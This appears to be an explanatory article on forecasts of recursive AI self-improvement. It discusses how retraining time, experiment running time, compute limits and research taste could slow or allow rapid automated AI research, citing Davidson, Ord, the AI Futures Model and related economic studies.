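Retraining would matter less if much of the progress came from improvements that don't require it. Forethought mentions better prompting, better tool use and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run, all of which a company can apply almost immediately. Fine-tuning can also improve a model without another pretraining run. Davidson left these improvements out of his analysis of retraining, and he thinks they could allow very fast progress.

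Ord is more doubtful that quick improvements alone could sustain an explosion. An AI system could repeatedly redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning can change the model more deeply, but it also has a minimum time because long answers take time to generate.

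A company can also continue its research while a model trains. Davidson's 20% estimate treats the two as separate stages, so overlapping them would reduce the delay. The new model would still lack any discovery made too late to include in its run.

### Experiments take time too

Before a company can train a better model, its researchers have to find out which ideas work. *Pseudocode for the model*, a draft for a simulation of AI research, divides each experiment into design, programming, running and analysis. Better AI speeds up every stage except running.

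Suppose an experiment takes two weeks to design and program, two weeks to run and one week to analyse. If AI does the design, programming and analysis ten times as fast but the run still takes two weeks, the total falls from 5 weeks to 2.3. By Amdahl's law, the whole experiment is therefore only about 2.2 times as fast.

The number of results can rise by more than this. In the draft, each research team can run up to three experiments at once. Our team originally finished one experiment every three weeks, because its own work took that long. With the faster AI, it could finish up to three every two weeks, which is 4.5 times the original rate. A company can therefore test independent ideas much faster, but a series of experiments that each depend on the last speeds up only 2.2 times.

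With the median values in Davidson and Houlden's model, having 30 times as many AI researchers makes software progress 2.8 times faster, while making each researcher think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster. Faster thinking helps more because it shortens work that researchers can't divide among themselves. The model doesn't include how long each experiment runs, so it may overestimate the benefit of faster thinking when researchers have to wait for results.

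The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats compute for experiments as an important bottleneck. The project's forecasters previously treated labour as the only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute made their median date for a "superhuman coder" about a year later, out of a total shift of five years. In their model, automating more of the coding helps less and less once an AI company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mostly on research taste, meaning how well the AI chooses experiments and learns from them.

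A shortage of compute and a long running time are different problems. More GPUs would let a company run more experiments at once, but they wouldn't make a month-long experiment finish in a day unless its work could be split across that many GPUs. Better research taste helps with both problems, because it reduces the number of experiments a company needs to run one after another.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback from AI progress to AI research is strong enough to sustain acceleration without growth in human labour or compute. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it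 is rising. The possible bottlenecks in their model include labour, data, and the compute used for training, experiments and running AI researchers.

Long training runs would slow this feedback more than they would affect whether it can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research, but the feedback still amplifies small improvements whenever its strength exceeds one. Davidson likewise concludes that retraining delays acceleration without preventing it. Both results come from simplified models rather than observations of automated research.

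Better data could narrow the range of forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and how much their models contribute to new discoveries. Ord proposes requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. With those figures, a forecaster could check whether training runs are getting shorter as AI takes over more of the research.
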